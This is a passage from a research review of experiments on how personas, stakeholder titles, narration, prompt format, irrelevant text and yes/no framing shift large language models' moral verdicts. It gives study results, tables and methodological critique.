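| GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.04 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Grok 4 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 2.3 |

In all 15 models, which now have newer successors, the persona effect was at least twice the noise. The effect ranged only from 0.66 to 1.04 points across models, while the noise varied more than thirtyfold. Choosing a different model would therefore have made the answers much more repeatable but not much less dependent on the persona. The team singled out some personas whose effects were far larger than average. One raised the models' mean rating for items about purity from 1.95 without a persona to 4.40, and another lowered it to 1.02.

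These are ratings of general principles, and a 0.75-point shift doesn't correspond to a known rate of flipped verdicts. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, used 131 real conflicts from a Reddit forum, each of which had split human judges evenly over who was at fault. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, all since replaced by newer models, rated blame on a scale from 1 (the narrator is at fault) to 5 (the others are). The team drew 500 personas from combinations of age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality.

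Ideology and personality had the strongest effects. Libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least and authoritarian-right personas blamed the narrator most. Social class made no significant difference. In GPT-4o, Claude and Llama, the average for every group stayed below 3, so personas changed how much the models blamed the narrator more than whom they blamed. However, averages can hide reversed verdicts in individual cases, and the team found enough disagreement between personas to stage debates about it.

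Liu and colleagues' wording of the personas probably enlarged these effects. They told the model to reflect "every" aspect of its identity in the judgement, so a persona's age or politics was almost bound to affect it. The descriptions also overlap, because the one for high openness includes liberal views and the one for low openness includes conservative views. Some of the apparent effect of personality may therefore be an effect of politics.

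A prompt without a persona isn't a neutral reference point either. GPT-4o scored 2.86 without a persona, higher than with any group of personas, while Llama and Qwen scored lower without one. The average across a panel of personas can therefore differ from the model's answer without a persona, even if the panel represents a wide range of views.

Making the model a party to the conflict had a much larger effect than any of this. GPT-4o, playing 100 of the personas, gave an average of 2.72 as an outside observer, 3.30 as the narrator and 1.82 as the narrator's opponent. Llama's averages were 2.71, 3.83 and 2.28. A simulated stakeholder who states concerns is expected to be partial, but partiality becomes a problem if the model gives the final verdict while playing one of the parties. The Skin-in-the-Game prompt comes close to this by having the model imagine itself as the decision-maker.

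*Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' choices under personas with those of real people from the groups the personas represent. The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The team put 10,000 such choices to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all now old. They tested the models without a persona and with 14 one-line personas in opposed pairs, such as conservative and progressive.

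For each persona, the team estimated how strongly nine attributes, such as age or social status, affected the choice of whom to spare. Each estimate a lies between −1 and 1, with 0 meaning no preference. The distance between two personas combines the differences on all nine attributes:

distance = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + … + (a₉ − b₉)²]

GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart, the largest distance for any pair. That distance could come from a difference of 0.16 on every attribute or 0.48 on just one. Much of it came from social status. The conservative persona favoured people of higher status, as GPT-4o usually does, while the progressive persona favoured people of lower status. Real conservatives and progressives differed only slightly, and no human group reversed the overall human preference on any attribute.

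The progressive persona also matched progressive people poorly. Its choices were a distance of 1.16 from theirs, whereas GPT-4o's choices without a persona were 0.85 from those of respondents as a whole. A panel built from such personas could therefore overstate how much the groups disagree. The results for Llama 2 are less reliable because it often declined to choose. It gave a valid answer to 93% of the scenarios without a persona, but to 7% with a conservative persona and 6% with a very religious one.

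### Names and favourite colours

A persona's politics may be a good reason for a different moral answer, but details such as its favourite colour are irrelevant. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested such details on 27 sets of questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families answered without a persona or with one that had either one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours.

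For each model and task, the team compared the score without a persona to the lowest score with any irrelevant persona detail. The difference was significant in 14–59% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of detail, and the score sometimes fell by almost 30 percentage points. Taking the lowest of six or twelve scores exaggerates the effect, because the lowest of several scores tends to be low by chance. But a regression across all the personas also found significant drops. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

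With moral dilemmas, the same experiment would have to count changed verdicts instead of errors. Until somebody runs it, the characters in *Ethics Training Agents* illustrate the risk. The engineer who represents pragmatic ethics has a name and a minor in media art and technology. These details make a character livelier in a classroom, but they could also affect its opinions in ways unrelated to pragmatism. An easy check would be to change the name and minor, keep the ethical outlook, and see whether the vote changes more often than it does between identical runs.

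### Titles of the people in the case

Authority may enter a structured judgement through the stakeholders' titles as well as the experts' personas. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (Lee, 2026) tested this in August 2026 on six models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.5 Low. The models judged disputes directly, without stakeholder steps. Lee ran every version 200 times per model, so chance is a much smaller concern than in the ADEPT debates.

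In one dispute, a professor and a student each claim the other struck first. One has a bruised face and a medical report. The other reports a more serious injury, a broken foot, but has no documentation. Lee swapped the two positions and counted how often the model's protective advice went to the student, the professor or both.

| Model | Student has the report: student / professor / both | Professor has the report: student / professor / both |
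|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61 / 0 / 139 | 2 / 95 / 103 |
| Qwen3-235B | 144 / 1 / 55 | 2 / 44 / 154 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 130 / 0 / 63 | 0 / 3 / 196 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 / 2 / 148 | 10 / 0 / 190 |
| Grok 4.5 Low | 2 / 0 / 198 | 0 / 0 / 200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 / 0 / 200 | 0 / 0 / 200 |

If titles made no difference, the report would help the student and the professor equally when each held it. In GPT-5.6 Terra, it led to advice for the student alone in 130 runs, but for the professor alone in only 3. The report also helped the student more in Qwen and Llama. In Claude it helped the professor more, with 95 runs compared with 61 for the student. Grok and Gemini almost always advised both. A general tendency to side with the higher-ranking person can't explain these results.

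The report and the bruise always appeared together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them led to the protection. The effect of the titles is clearer because nothing else changed. It is harder to say whether this effect is a bias, because professors often have power over students, and a mediator might reasonably consider that when deciding who needs protection.

Some models' judgements are harder to defend in the case where a surgeon and a painter had the same eye injury and blamed each other. When the prompt didn't mention their occupations, all six models treated the two equally in every run. When Lee added the occupations, Grok blamed the painter in 193 of 200 runs, Qwen in 171 and Gemini in 146, while the other three models hardly changed. In the explanations, the models used occupation as evidence of how the accident happened, citing the swing of a paintbrush and the surgeon's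 steady hands.

Titles can also have opposite effects in closely related cases. In one disaster scenario, two injured people needed the only sleeping bag. When a head nurse had a stiff hand and the other person was a student nurse, Llama gave the bag to the head nurse in all 200 runs. When a surgeon had the stiff hand and the other person was a nurse, the surgeon received it in only 33 runs. Removing the titles can make a model more likely to decline to choose. When the person with the stiff hand also had a medical report, Claude declined in 44 runs with the titles surgeon and nurse, and in 194 without them.

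Lee gave titles to the parties, not the advisers, so these results apply to how a structured prompt describes its stakeholders. They don't show whether "a leading professor of ethics" would have more influence on a simulated panel than "an ethicist" making the same argument.

### Is it a defect if the verdict depends on the panel?

Zohny considers it useful that the results depend on who is on the panel. He judges ADEPT partly by how its results change with the choice of members, and in the article for the Uehiro Oxford Institute he calls it a laboratory for moral reasoning rather than an oracle. Human ethics committees also reach different conclusions with different members, but normally only one set of members considers a case, so nobody learns what another would have decided. Moral theories disagree about taking a ventilator from one patient to save another, and there would be little point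 in consulting a care ethicist or a Kantian if replacing one with the other never changed the result.

The first objection is that the panel's membership may decide which patient loses the ventilator, although it has no bearing on that patient's needs or rights. Whoever selects the members can therefore select the result. Human committees have this problem too, but their members can hold the views they argue for and answer for their votes. In ADEPT, one model plays every member, so agreement among its personas is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people. Zohny notes that both panels may have chosen the lottery because o3 leans towards options that look fair and uncontroversial. The Moral Machine results also raise the concern that a persona may misrepresent the people it stands for.

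Zohny says the factual inputs stayed the same in both debates, but in the second, the legal arbiter said that no English authority supports withdrawing a ventilator solely to give it to someone else. The case description did not include this claim. If it is true, the first panel lacked relevant information, and the change in votes partly reflects ignorance rather than moral disagreement. If it is false, the second panel relied on an error. ADEPT doesn't check such claims, and Zohny found that the care ethicist had cited studies inaccurately. Giving both panels the same verified summary of the law would remove the difference in legal information and leave the moral differences.

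*OMIT the Action* (2026) offers a way to tell a moral disagreement from an unstable persona. Five personas (utilitarian, Kantian, virtue ethicist, care ethicist and contractualist) answer two versions of a question, worded so that preferring the same outcome in both requires a yes to one and a no to the other. The researchers count a philosophical conflict only if two personas consistently prefer opposite outcomes. A persona that gives the same answer to both versions has changed its preferred outcome with the wording, so its answers don't count towards a conflict. The method does not assume that the personas' answers are correct.

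Disagreement that passes such a test is worth showing to whoever has to decide, along with the votes and the reasons. A hospital that wants a single rule from the panel also needs to justify its choice of personas in a way that doesn't depend on the result. Otherwise, the 4–2 vote for the lottery is weak evidence of whether the lottery is fair, because a different set of six personas might have voted 4–2 for something else.

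## How the case is worded and who narrates it

The experiments on wording and narration test only the first step of a structured moral judgement, the description of the case. The models read a story or a single sentence and give a verdict, a rating or advice, without listing stakeholders or consulting experts.

The largest of them, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva published in March 2026, uses 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The possible verdicts are that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one is at fault, or that the post gives too little information to judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eleven altered versions of each post. Four models, all of which now have successors, judged each version once, producing about 129,000 judgements. They also judged each original post three times, and the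 most frequent verdict served as the reference.

### Small edits, persuasion and a new narrator

Three of the eleven versions had surface edits, such as removing a minor sentence or adding one about the weather. Six added a persuasion cue, for example "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The last two changed the narration. The table shows how often each type of edit changed the verdict.

| Model | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Change of narrator | Noise floor |
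|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

In 58% of these flips, the narrator went from blamed to cleared or the reverse, a change that matters to the person asking. The share was 28% for GPT-4.1, which mostly moved between neighbouring verdicts, and 78% for Qwen.

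Surface edits probably have a small effect of their own, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that these edits do little more than chance. Their noise floor counts any disagreement among three runs, while their flip rate compares one new run with the majority of those three, so the floor is too high for the comparison. If a model gives the minority answer to a two-way question 10% of the time, three runs disagree in 27% of cases, but a fourth run departs from their majority in only 12%. The right floor is between one third and two thirds of the published one, or about 3–6% on average. The effect is clearest in GPT-4.1, which has a flip rate of 7.3% against a corrected floor of under 3%.

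### When self-defence backfires

One of the posts comes from a man whose girlfriend often suffers severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. When she asks him to make her an Earl Grey, he asks whether she is sure and tries to nudge her to reconsider. She feels judged. Three of the four models found no one at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend.

One edit replaced the narrator's closing question, which asked whether he was wrong to question her decision, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." The edit did not change what he had done with the tea. The new sentence was meant to help him, but three of the four models changed their verdict from no one at fault to the narrator at fault. Claude now called him "paternalistic", and Qwen called him "judgmental and unsupportive".

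Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models take self-criticism as honest and self-defence as a reason for suspicion. But the edit that added the self-defence also deleted a sign that the man was willing to hear he had been wrong. In another of their examples, the self-justifying version drops the sentence "I felt bad for blowing up". A version that added the defence but kept the doubt would show which of the two changes turns the models against the narrator.

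The tea case is also extreme. Across all posts, self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, and the claim that most people thought the narrator had overreacted raised it by 4.3 points.

Even so, the three cues meant to help the narrator hurt more often than they helped, moving 1,404 verdicts from cleared to blamed and 938 from blamed to cleared. Stray flips don't alone explain this, because the surface edits mostly moved verdicts the other way, with 239 flips towards blame and 490 towards clearing. These two figures come from subtracting the other edits from the published totals. Whether a flip is a mistake depends on the cue. "They've done this kind of thing before" is new evidence about the other party if it is true, while a narrator's confidence in his own innocence is weak evidence about the act.

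### Changing who tells the story

The 24.3% flip rate for a change of narrator combines a first-person and a third-person rewrite, although the original posts were already in the first person. The first-person rewrite removed the forum's vocabulary and ended with a general question such as "Am I at fault?", and it still flipped 21.3% of the verdicts. The third-person rewrite, which calls the narrator "the main person", flipped 27.3%. Changing "I" to "the main person" may therefore add only about six points to an effect that has other causes.

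The answer labels changed along with the story, which is a likely cause of the flips. The models judged the original posts using the forum's own labels, such as "You're the Asshole" and "Everyone Sucks Here", but judged the rewrites using labels such as "at fault" and "everyone at fault". A person can be at fault without deserving the insult, so some of the flips may be consistent answers to a different question. This would fit the shift from blaming one party to blaming everyone, but not the accompanying rise in "no one at fault".

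The rewrites may also have lost facts. Two reviewers checked 100 altered stories and found the central conflict intact in all of them, but one noted unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8. In a published example, an ex-boyfriend gives the narrator a gaming chair because the narrator needs one, and after the break-up he tells the narrator to keep it. The third-person version leaves out the need and the break-up, both of which could affect who should have the chair. A cleaner experiment would keep the labels fixed and check each rewrite for missing facts.

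A more recent test avoids the problem with the labels. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, took 200 posts from the same forum and rewrote each so that the poster became "Person A". The models answered both versions in free text, and another model judged which answer, if either, put less blame on the poster. If a is the share of posts on which the first-person version drew the milder answer and b the share on which the third-person version did, then

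score = a + ½(1 − a − b) = ½ + ½(a − b)

A score of 0.5 means a model was equally lenient, on average, towards the first-person and third-person versions of the posts. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so these three newer models were no more lenient on average when the person asking was the person they were judging. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, which means the first-person version got the milder answer on 12 more posts in every hundred than the third-person version did.

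Shifts towards milder and harsher answers cancel out in these scores, so they don't show that the newer models' verdicts are stable. The older study counted flips in either direction, so both results can be true of the same model. The forum's top comment also blamed the poster in every case used, so the results provide little evidence of what happens when opinion favours the poster.

The wording can also make the model a character in the case. *ABHBench* (2026) compares casting the model as an android that has to act with asking it what "an android" should do. It reports that this change of viewpoint altered how often models, including Gemma 3 27B and o3, chose to shoot, and concludes that answers given as an observer can't substitute for decisions made as the actor. Liu and colleagues similarly found large shifts when a model judged a conflict while playing one of the parties. In a structured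 procedure, asking the model to imagine itself as the council may therefore produce a different answer from asking what the council should do.

None of these rewrites tells the story from the other side's point of view. In the shelter case, that would mean comparing a shopkeeper's account with a guest's. Such accounts usually differ in what they include as well as in who speaks, so a model could reasonably change its verdict. Agreeing with both accounts is harder to defend, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite earlier work by Cheng and colleagues in which models did this in nearly half the conflicts.

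### The same story under different instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the instructions while leaving the story unchanged. Besides swapping the order of the verdict and the explanation, they ran one test that moved the instructions from the user's message to the system message (a separate text that developers use to set a model's general behaviour). Another test removed the instructions and labels so that the model could reply with free-form advice. The table gives the flip rates on 100 unaltered posts, compared with the standard format.

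| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in system message | Free advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model across repeated runs of the same prompt, but its judgements changed the most in response to the system message. Consistency across reruns therefore doesn't rule out other kinds of sensitivity. The position of the instructions may not be the only cause, because the published system message also shortens the label definitions.

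Models blamed only one side in 78.8% of verdicts when the instructions were in the system message, 71.0% in the standard format, and 67.2% when the explanation came first. Writing out the reasons before choosing a label seems to have made verdicts of shared or no blame more likely. The format also affected the verdicts of models with a separate reasoning mode.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call the format the main source of instability, but they tested format and narrator on different samples, so the two effects can't be compared directly. For the format test, they chose equal numbers of posts from the four main verdicts, so half the posts had verdicts of "everyone" or "no one", which flip most easily. In the full set, by contrast, 55.6% of verdicts put the other party alone at fault. Even on the less stable sample, the two format changes that kept the labels flipped slightly fewer verdicts than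 the change of narrator did on the full set, and only free advice clearly flipped more.

Roughly six in ten verdicts stayed the same across the three formats with set labels, though the abstract gives a much lower figure. The main text reports that 35.2% of verdicts changed across these formats, so 64.8% matched, and an appendix gives 59–68% matching for the four models on the larger sample of 1,200 texts. The abstract reports that only 35.7% matched across "all three protocols". That figure is less well supported and probably includes free advice, because the main text reports that 56–74% of verdicts changed once that format was in the comparison.

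An instruction about tone can also shift a model's judgement. Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash to engage more openly with the user's perspective but reach the same conclusion they otherwise would have. Some of the conclusions changed anyway. Claude's score for leniency towards the person asking rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54.

### Why free advice blames the narrator less

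In the standard format, 38.2% of verdicts found the narrator alone at fault, compared with 9.2% under free advice. The classifier could not identify a verdict in about 21% of the free answers. Even if all of them had contained a verdict against the narrator, the share would have reached only about 30%, so they can't account for the whole fall. Where free advice changed whether the narrator was blamed, it cleared the narrator 775 times and added blame 100 times.

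The most likely reason is that the instructions create a different task. A prompt with labels requires the model to say who is at fault or explicitly decline to. When given only the story, the models mostly offered sympathy and practical suggestions. A reply such as "you could apologise and ask what she needs" may imply that the narrator did something wrong, but it doesn't give a verdict.

This also makes free answers hard to classify. GPT-4.1-mini sorted them into the five verdicts, according to the paper's methods section, though a note under its results lists Gemini. In a check on 59 answers, two human raters agreed with each other on 67.8%. One agreed with the classifier on 47.5% and the other on 55.9%. The classifier found no verdict in 40% of the answers, while the humans found none in 15–19%. Some of the 55% flip rate therefore comes from the classifier rather than the models.

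Agreement was much higher on the simpler question of whether an answer blamed the narrator, with a kappa of 0.79–0.90 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). The fall in blame is therefore better supported than the flip rate, but it may be larger or smaller in newer models. Isley and colleagues collected free-text replies to about 1,900 cases in which the top comment had told the poster they were wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agreed with that comment in roughly half of the cases, and Llama 4 Scout in fewer than a fifth. There are no set-label verdicts on the same posts, so it is unknown how much the free format reduced blame.

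### Why close cases flip most

The tea case started from "no one at fault", the verdict that flipped most often. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give two figures for how often: 30.2% when they introduce the case, and 54.0% in their breakdown by verdict. The breakdown can't be right for the full set of judgements. It gives flip rates of 8.9% for "other party at fault", 29.8% for "narrator at fault" and 50.6% for "everyone at fault". With 55.6% of the original verdicts in the first group, the overall flip rate would have to be at least

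0.556 × 8.9% + 0.444 × 29.8% ≈ 18%

unless the models chose the fifth verdict, "more information needed", far more often than they seem to have done. The reported overall rate is 12.4%, which the lower figure of 30.2% fits better.

When a model judges that no one or everyone is at fault, it is often close to giving a different verdict. If it almost blamed the narrator of the tea story, a slightly less sympathetic sentence can be enough to change the verdict, but the same sentence would have no effect in a story about theft.

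To measure closeness, the researchers ran 200 posts 15 times each and calculated the normalised entropy of the verdicts:

NE = −(Σ pₖ log pₖ) / log 5

Here pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k. The entropy is 0 if every run agrees and 1 if the five verdicts are equally common. They calculated it from 14 of the runs and kept the remaining one as the reference for counting flips, so that no run entered both measures. Posts with higher entropy flipped more often in all four models, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.49. The abstract reports 0.37–0.71, perhaps from an analysis that didn't separate the runs.

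The predicted flip rate was 15–25% at an entropy of 0.05 and 35–55% at 0.4. An entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a split of about nine runs to five between two verdicts. With that split, two runs of the identical prompt would disagree 46% of the time (2 × 9/14 × 5/14), so chance alone could produce the flip rate in these close cases. At 0.05, reruns would disagree only about 3% of the time, so most of the flips must come from the edits.

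Judgements therefore flip most often in close cases, but a single flip in a close case is the weakest evidence that wording matters. The tea case is stronger evidence than an ordinary close case because three models' judgements moved in the same direction.

### Feelings and irrelevant passages

A narrator's stated emotion can change how a model rates an act. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotions to short descriptions, as in "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy", where the alternative was adopting one from a shelter. Seven models rated how acceptable each act was on a scale from 1 to 7. On 4,678 contested situations, positive emotions raised Qwen3 8B's average rating by 1.21 points and negative ones lowered it by 1.15. GPT-5.1's average rose by only 0.12 and fell by only 0.24. Although remorse is a negative emotion,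 it raised acceptability ratings.

A second test used claims with an agreed answer. For example, expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner is reasonable on an anniversary, but not because the speaker has cheated on him. After the same emotion was added to all the claims in a group, models rated the unreasonable ones above the reasonable ones in 3–20% of groups, depending on the model and emotion. The rate for GPT-5.1 was 3–4%, low enough that chance may explain much of it.

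Four human raters showed no common pattern on 100 of the situations. With a negative emotion, one rater's average rating fell by 0.26 points and another's rose by 0.85. Four people are too few to show how humans in general respond. Remorse may also be a fair reason to think better of a person, even if it doesn't make the act any better.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* goes further by adding passages that have nothing to do with the case. The researchers used 30 short pleasant, neutral or unpleasant passages, such as a quiet breakfast or an encounter with a foul-smelling drunk at a station. They put each passage before a dilemma and linked the two with the word "Later". The table shows the average probability of the moral choice in clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

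| Model | No passage | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The largest fall, almost 30 points, was in Llama, but a neutral passage also produced a fall of about 20 points. Most of the effect in Llama therefore came from adding any extra text, and only about nine points came from the unpleasant mood. In Qwen, nearly the whole fall came from the mood.

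The models may also have treated the passages as more relevant than the researchers did, because the passages described what "you" had just experienced and the question was what "you" would do next. In one reasoning trace, Qwen inferred that a bad experience with an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood. That inference is a sensible basis for predicting how somebody will behave, but a poor reason for choosing what is right.

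These results seem to conflict with Tennant and colleagues' finding that models largely ignore small talk. Much of the difference probably comes from the models, since they tested much larger and newer ones than the three whose results changed most here. GPT-4.1 lost only one percentage point, which would rarely change a verdict. The amount of text also differs. The passages averaged 941 characters, and many of the dilemmas were only a sentence or two long. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva inserted a single irrelevant sentence into a much longer post, 8.1% of verdicts flipped, close to their published noise floor.

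Irrelevant text can still shift the judgements of larger models. When GPT-4.1 had to call everyday actions good, acceptable or wrong, a neutral passage raised the average probability of "wrong" from 29.0% to 35.5%. An unpleasant passage raised it less, to 32.8%. Irrelevant text had more effect on these open judgements than on the choice to help an injured person, and its mood was not the main reason.

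## How the question and the answer options are put

A structured moral judgement ends with a question and a set of permitted answers, and both can affect the verdict even if every earlier step stays the same. The experiments on this last step gave a model a short dilemma and asked it to choose an option, answer yes or no, or agree or disagree with a proposal. They did not use a stakeholder procedure.

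### From "Case 1" to "(A)"

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an experiment by Takemoto with the driverless-car dilemmas of the Moral Machine. Each prompt told the model to pick one of two outcomes, "Case 1" or "Case 2". Oh and Demberg then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the outcomes. With the new labels, LLaMA 2 7B almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. Its apparent preferences, such as sparing older people over younger ones, almost entirely reversed.

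Takemoto's program distributed the characters unevenly between the two cases, so a model that picked the same label every time would appear to have a preference about age. Case 1 favoured the old in 6,385 of the 8,456 dilemmas that contrasted old and young, so a model that always picked Case 1 would have seemed to favour the old 76% of the time. After Oh and Demberg balanced the cases, some preferences disappeared. One version of OLMo, an open model, chose Case 2 in 99% of 50,000 dilemmas.

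The table shows how often four models, all now old, picked a different outcome after a change to the balanced prompts.

| Model | New labels "(A)" and "(B)" | Labels swapped, outcomes in the same order | Outcomes swapped, labels in the same order | Two vertical bars added between sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 53% | 65% | 52% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 10% | 78% | 12% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 36% | 39% | 43% | 28% |
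| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 20% | 37% | 19% | 11% |

The two kinds of swap help separate label effects from position effects. If a model always picked whichever outcome came first, swapping only the labels would change none of its choices, and swapping the outcomes would change all of them. Mistral's figures of 10% and 78% are close to this pattern. A model that always picked the label "Case 1" would change every choice after either swap.

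Some of these changes are due to chance, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.6. The comparison doesn't include a rerun of the identical prompt to measure how many, but the vertical bars give a rough idea. They changed 11% of LLaMA 3.1 70B's choices, which leaves about nine percentage points that the new labels may have added. The models were much steadier in scenarios without a moral conflict, where Oh and Demberg found high accuracy across the variants.

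### A tendency to answer "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative US sample of 285 people. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, all long out of date. The models either gave advice or answered as if they were participants.

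In moral dilemmas, the models usually preferred doing nothing to acting, and this omission bias was stronger than in people. A second study with 490 participants found the same result. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when the question was rephrased so that "no" meant the opposite decision. People did not have this bias. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, these patterns held across models, prompting methods and types of dilemma.

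A single question can't distinguish a bias toward inaction from a bias toward answering "no". If the question is "Should the council close the shelter?", either bias would lead a model to answer "no". Asking "Should the council leave the shelter open?" separates them. A model biased toward inaction will now answer "yes", while a model biased toward "no" will still answer "no" and so recommend closure.

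### Separating the stance from the bias

When a model contradicts itself across two such questions, it may be influenced by the verdict that "yes" expresses, by the word itself, or by its position, since "yes" usually comes first in "yes or no". Haonan Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates these three influences, using dilemmas taken mostly word for word from the materials of Cheung and colleagues.

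Between June and August 2026, Huang put 20 dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models at various reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations. The main analysis uses 18 of the dilemmas, because the models often refused to answer the other two, which were about a vet. In each dilemma, one action breaks a moral rule or harms someone for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. Huang varied the form of the question but kept each dilemma's story the same across about 1.35 million calls.

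In the shelter case, two of the questions would be "Do you approve of closing the shelter?" and "Do you oppose closing the shelter?" Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports closure when "yes" expresses support, as in the first question. Let p₋ be the probability that it supports closure when "no" expresses support, as in the second. Then

stance: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias: b = p₊ − p₋

Both z and b range from −1 to 1. If p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.4, then z = 0.3, a mild leaning towards closure, and b = 0.5, a strong pull towards "yes". This model answers "yes" 90% of the time when asked whether it approves of closure, and 60% of the time when asked whether it opposes closure. Asking only the first question would therefore show 90% support for closure, while asking only the second would show 40%. A model with the same stance and no bias would support closure 65% of the time under either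 question.

The method treats approving and opposing as opposites, although a person can do neither. A neutral model might reasonably answer "no" to both questions, which would look like a bias towards "no". Huang's results make neutrality unlikely as a general explanation for the bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning off, both rated nearly all the dilemmas as close calls. If neutrality caused the bias, both models should have favoured "no", but only Sonnet did.

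### The word and its position

To separate the word from its position, Huang measured b once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" printed first:

word term = ½ (b with "yes" first + b with "no" first)

position term = ½ (b with "yes" first − b with "no" first)

The two terms add up to the bias in the usual "yes or no" format. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off, the sum is

−0.91 = −0.70 − 0.21

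The −0.70 is a bias towards the word "no", and the −0.21 is a bias towards whichever answer comes last. In "yes or no", both favour "no", and the total is −0.70 − 0.21 = −0.91. This is close to the limit of −1, which a model would reach by always answering "no", both when asked whether it approves and when asked whether it opposes. In "no or yes", the two biases oppose each other, and the total is −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49. Alternating the order would therefore cancel only the smaller bias.

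The direction of this result is more certain than its size, because Sonnet 4.5 often failed to give a readable yes or no, so only 43% of the matched sets of answers were complete. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar pattern, with a bias of −0.74 that came about equally from the word and its position. But GPT-5.4 mini, another of these more recent models, leaned towards "yes" at low reasoning effort, with a bias of +0.19. Position contributed almost nothing to that bias.

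### A pull towards the affirmative verdict

Even when the order of the options is balanced, a yes/no question can't distinguish a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for affirming what the question proposes. Huang therefore had the models answer with neutral labels, as in "A for yes or B for no". Each question had eight versions, which varied whether it used "approve" or "oppose", whether A meant yes or no, and which option was printed first. Averaging over these versions cancels any preference for a letter or a position and leaves verdict attachment, a preference for the affirmative answer whatever its label.

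GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off had the largest verdict attachment, at +0.42 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58). With a bias of that size, the model would give an affirmative answer 71% of the time on a dilemma where it was otherwise undecided. Yet in the ordinary yes/no test its bias was −0.08 and its word term −0.03, neither clearly different from zero. Luna would therefore rank among the best models, and Sonnet 4.5 as the worst, in a test that balanced only the questions and the printed order.

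There are two possible explanations for why the yes/no test didn't show this bias. The word term combines a model's preference for a word with its preference for a verdict, so a model that tends to affirm but avoids the word "yes" could score close to zero. Huang reads the result this way, as a bias that was present but hidden. Alternatively, the bias may arise only when the model has to translate its answer into another label. Luna showed the bias with all five sets of labels that Huang crossed in this way, at every reasoning setting, so it isn't specific to the letters A and B. But every set required some translation, so this doesn't rule out the second explanation.

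Much of Luna's +0.42 verdict attachment depends on switching between "approve" and "oppose". In a supplementary test, Huang replaced that pair with two complete questions, each proposing one of the courses of action. The attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, and the intervals included zero. A council that asked "Should the town close the shelter?" and "Should the town keep the shelter open?" might therefore see little of the effect.

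### When firm opinions hide a bias

A model may have a low average bias because it is robust to changes in the question, or because its opinions about the test cases are too firm for the wording to change its answer. To distinguish these possibilities, Huang first estimated each model's stance without asking yes/no questions. The models rated how acceptable, right or advisable each course of action was, on scales that varied in length and direction. The difference between the average ratings of the two courses gives a stance θ between −1 and 1.

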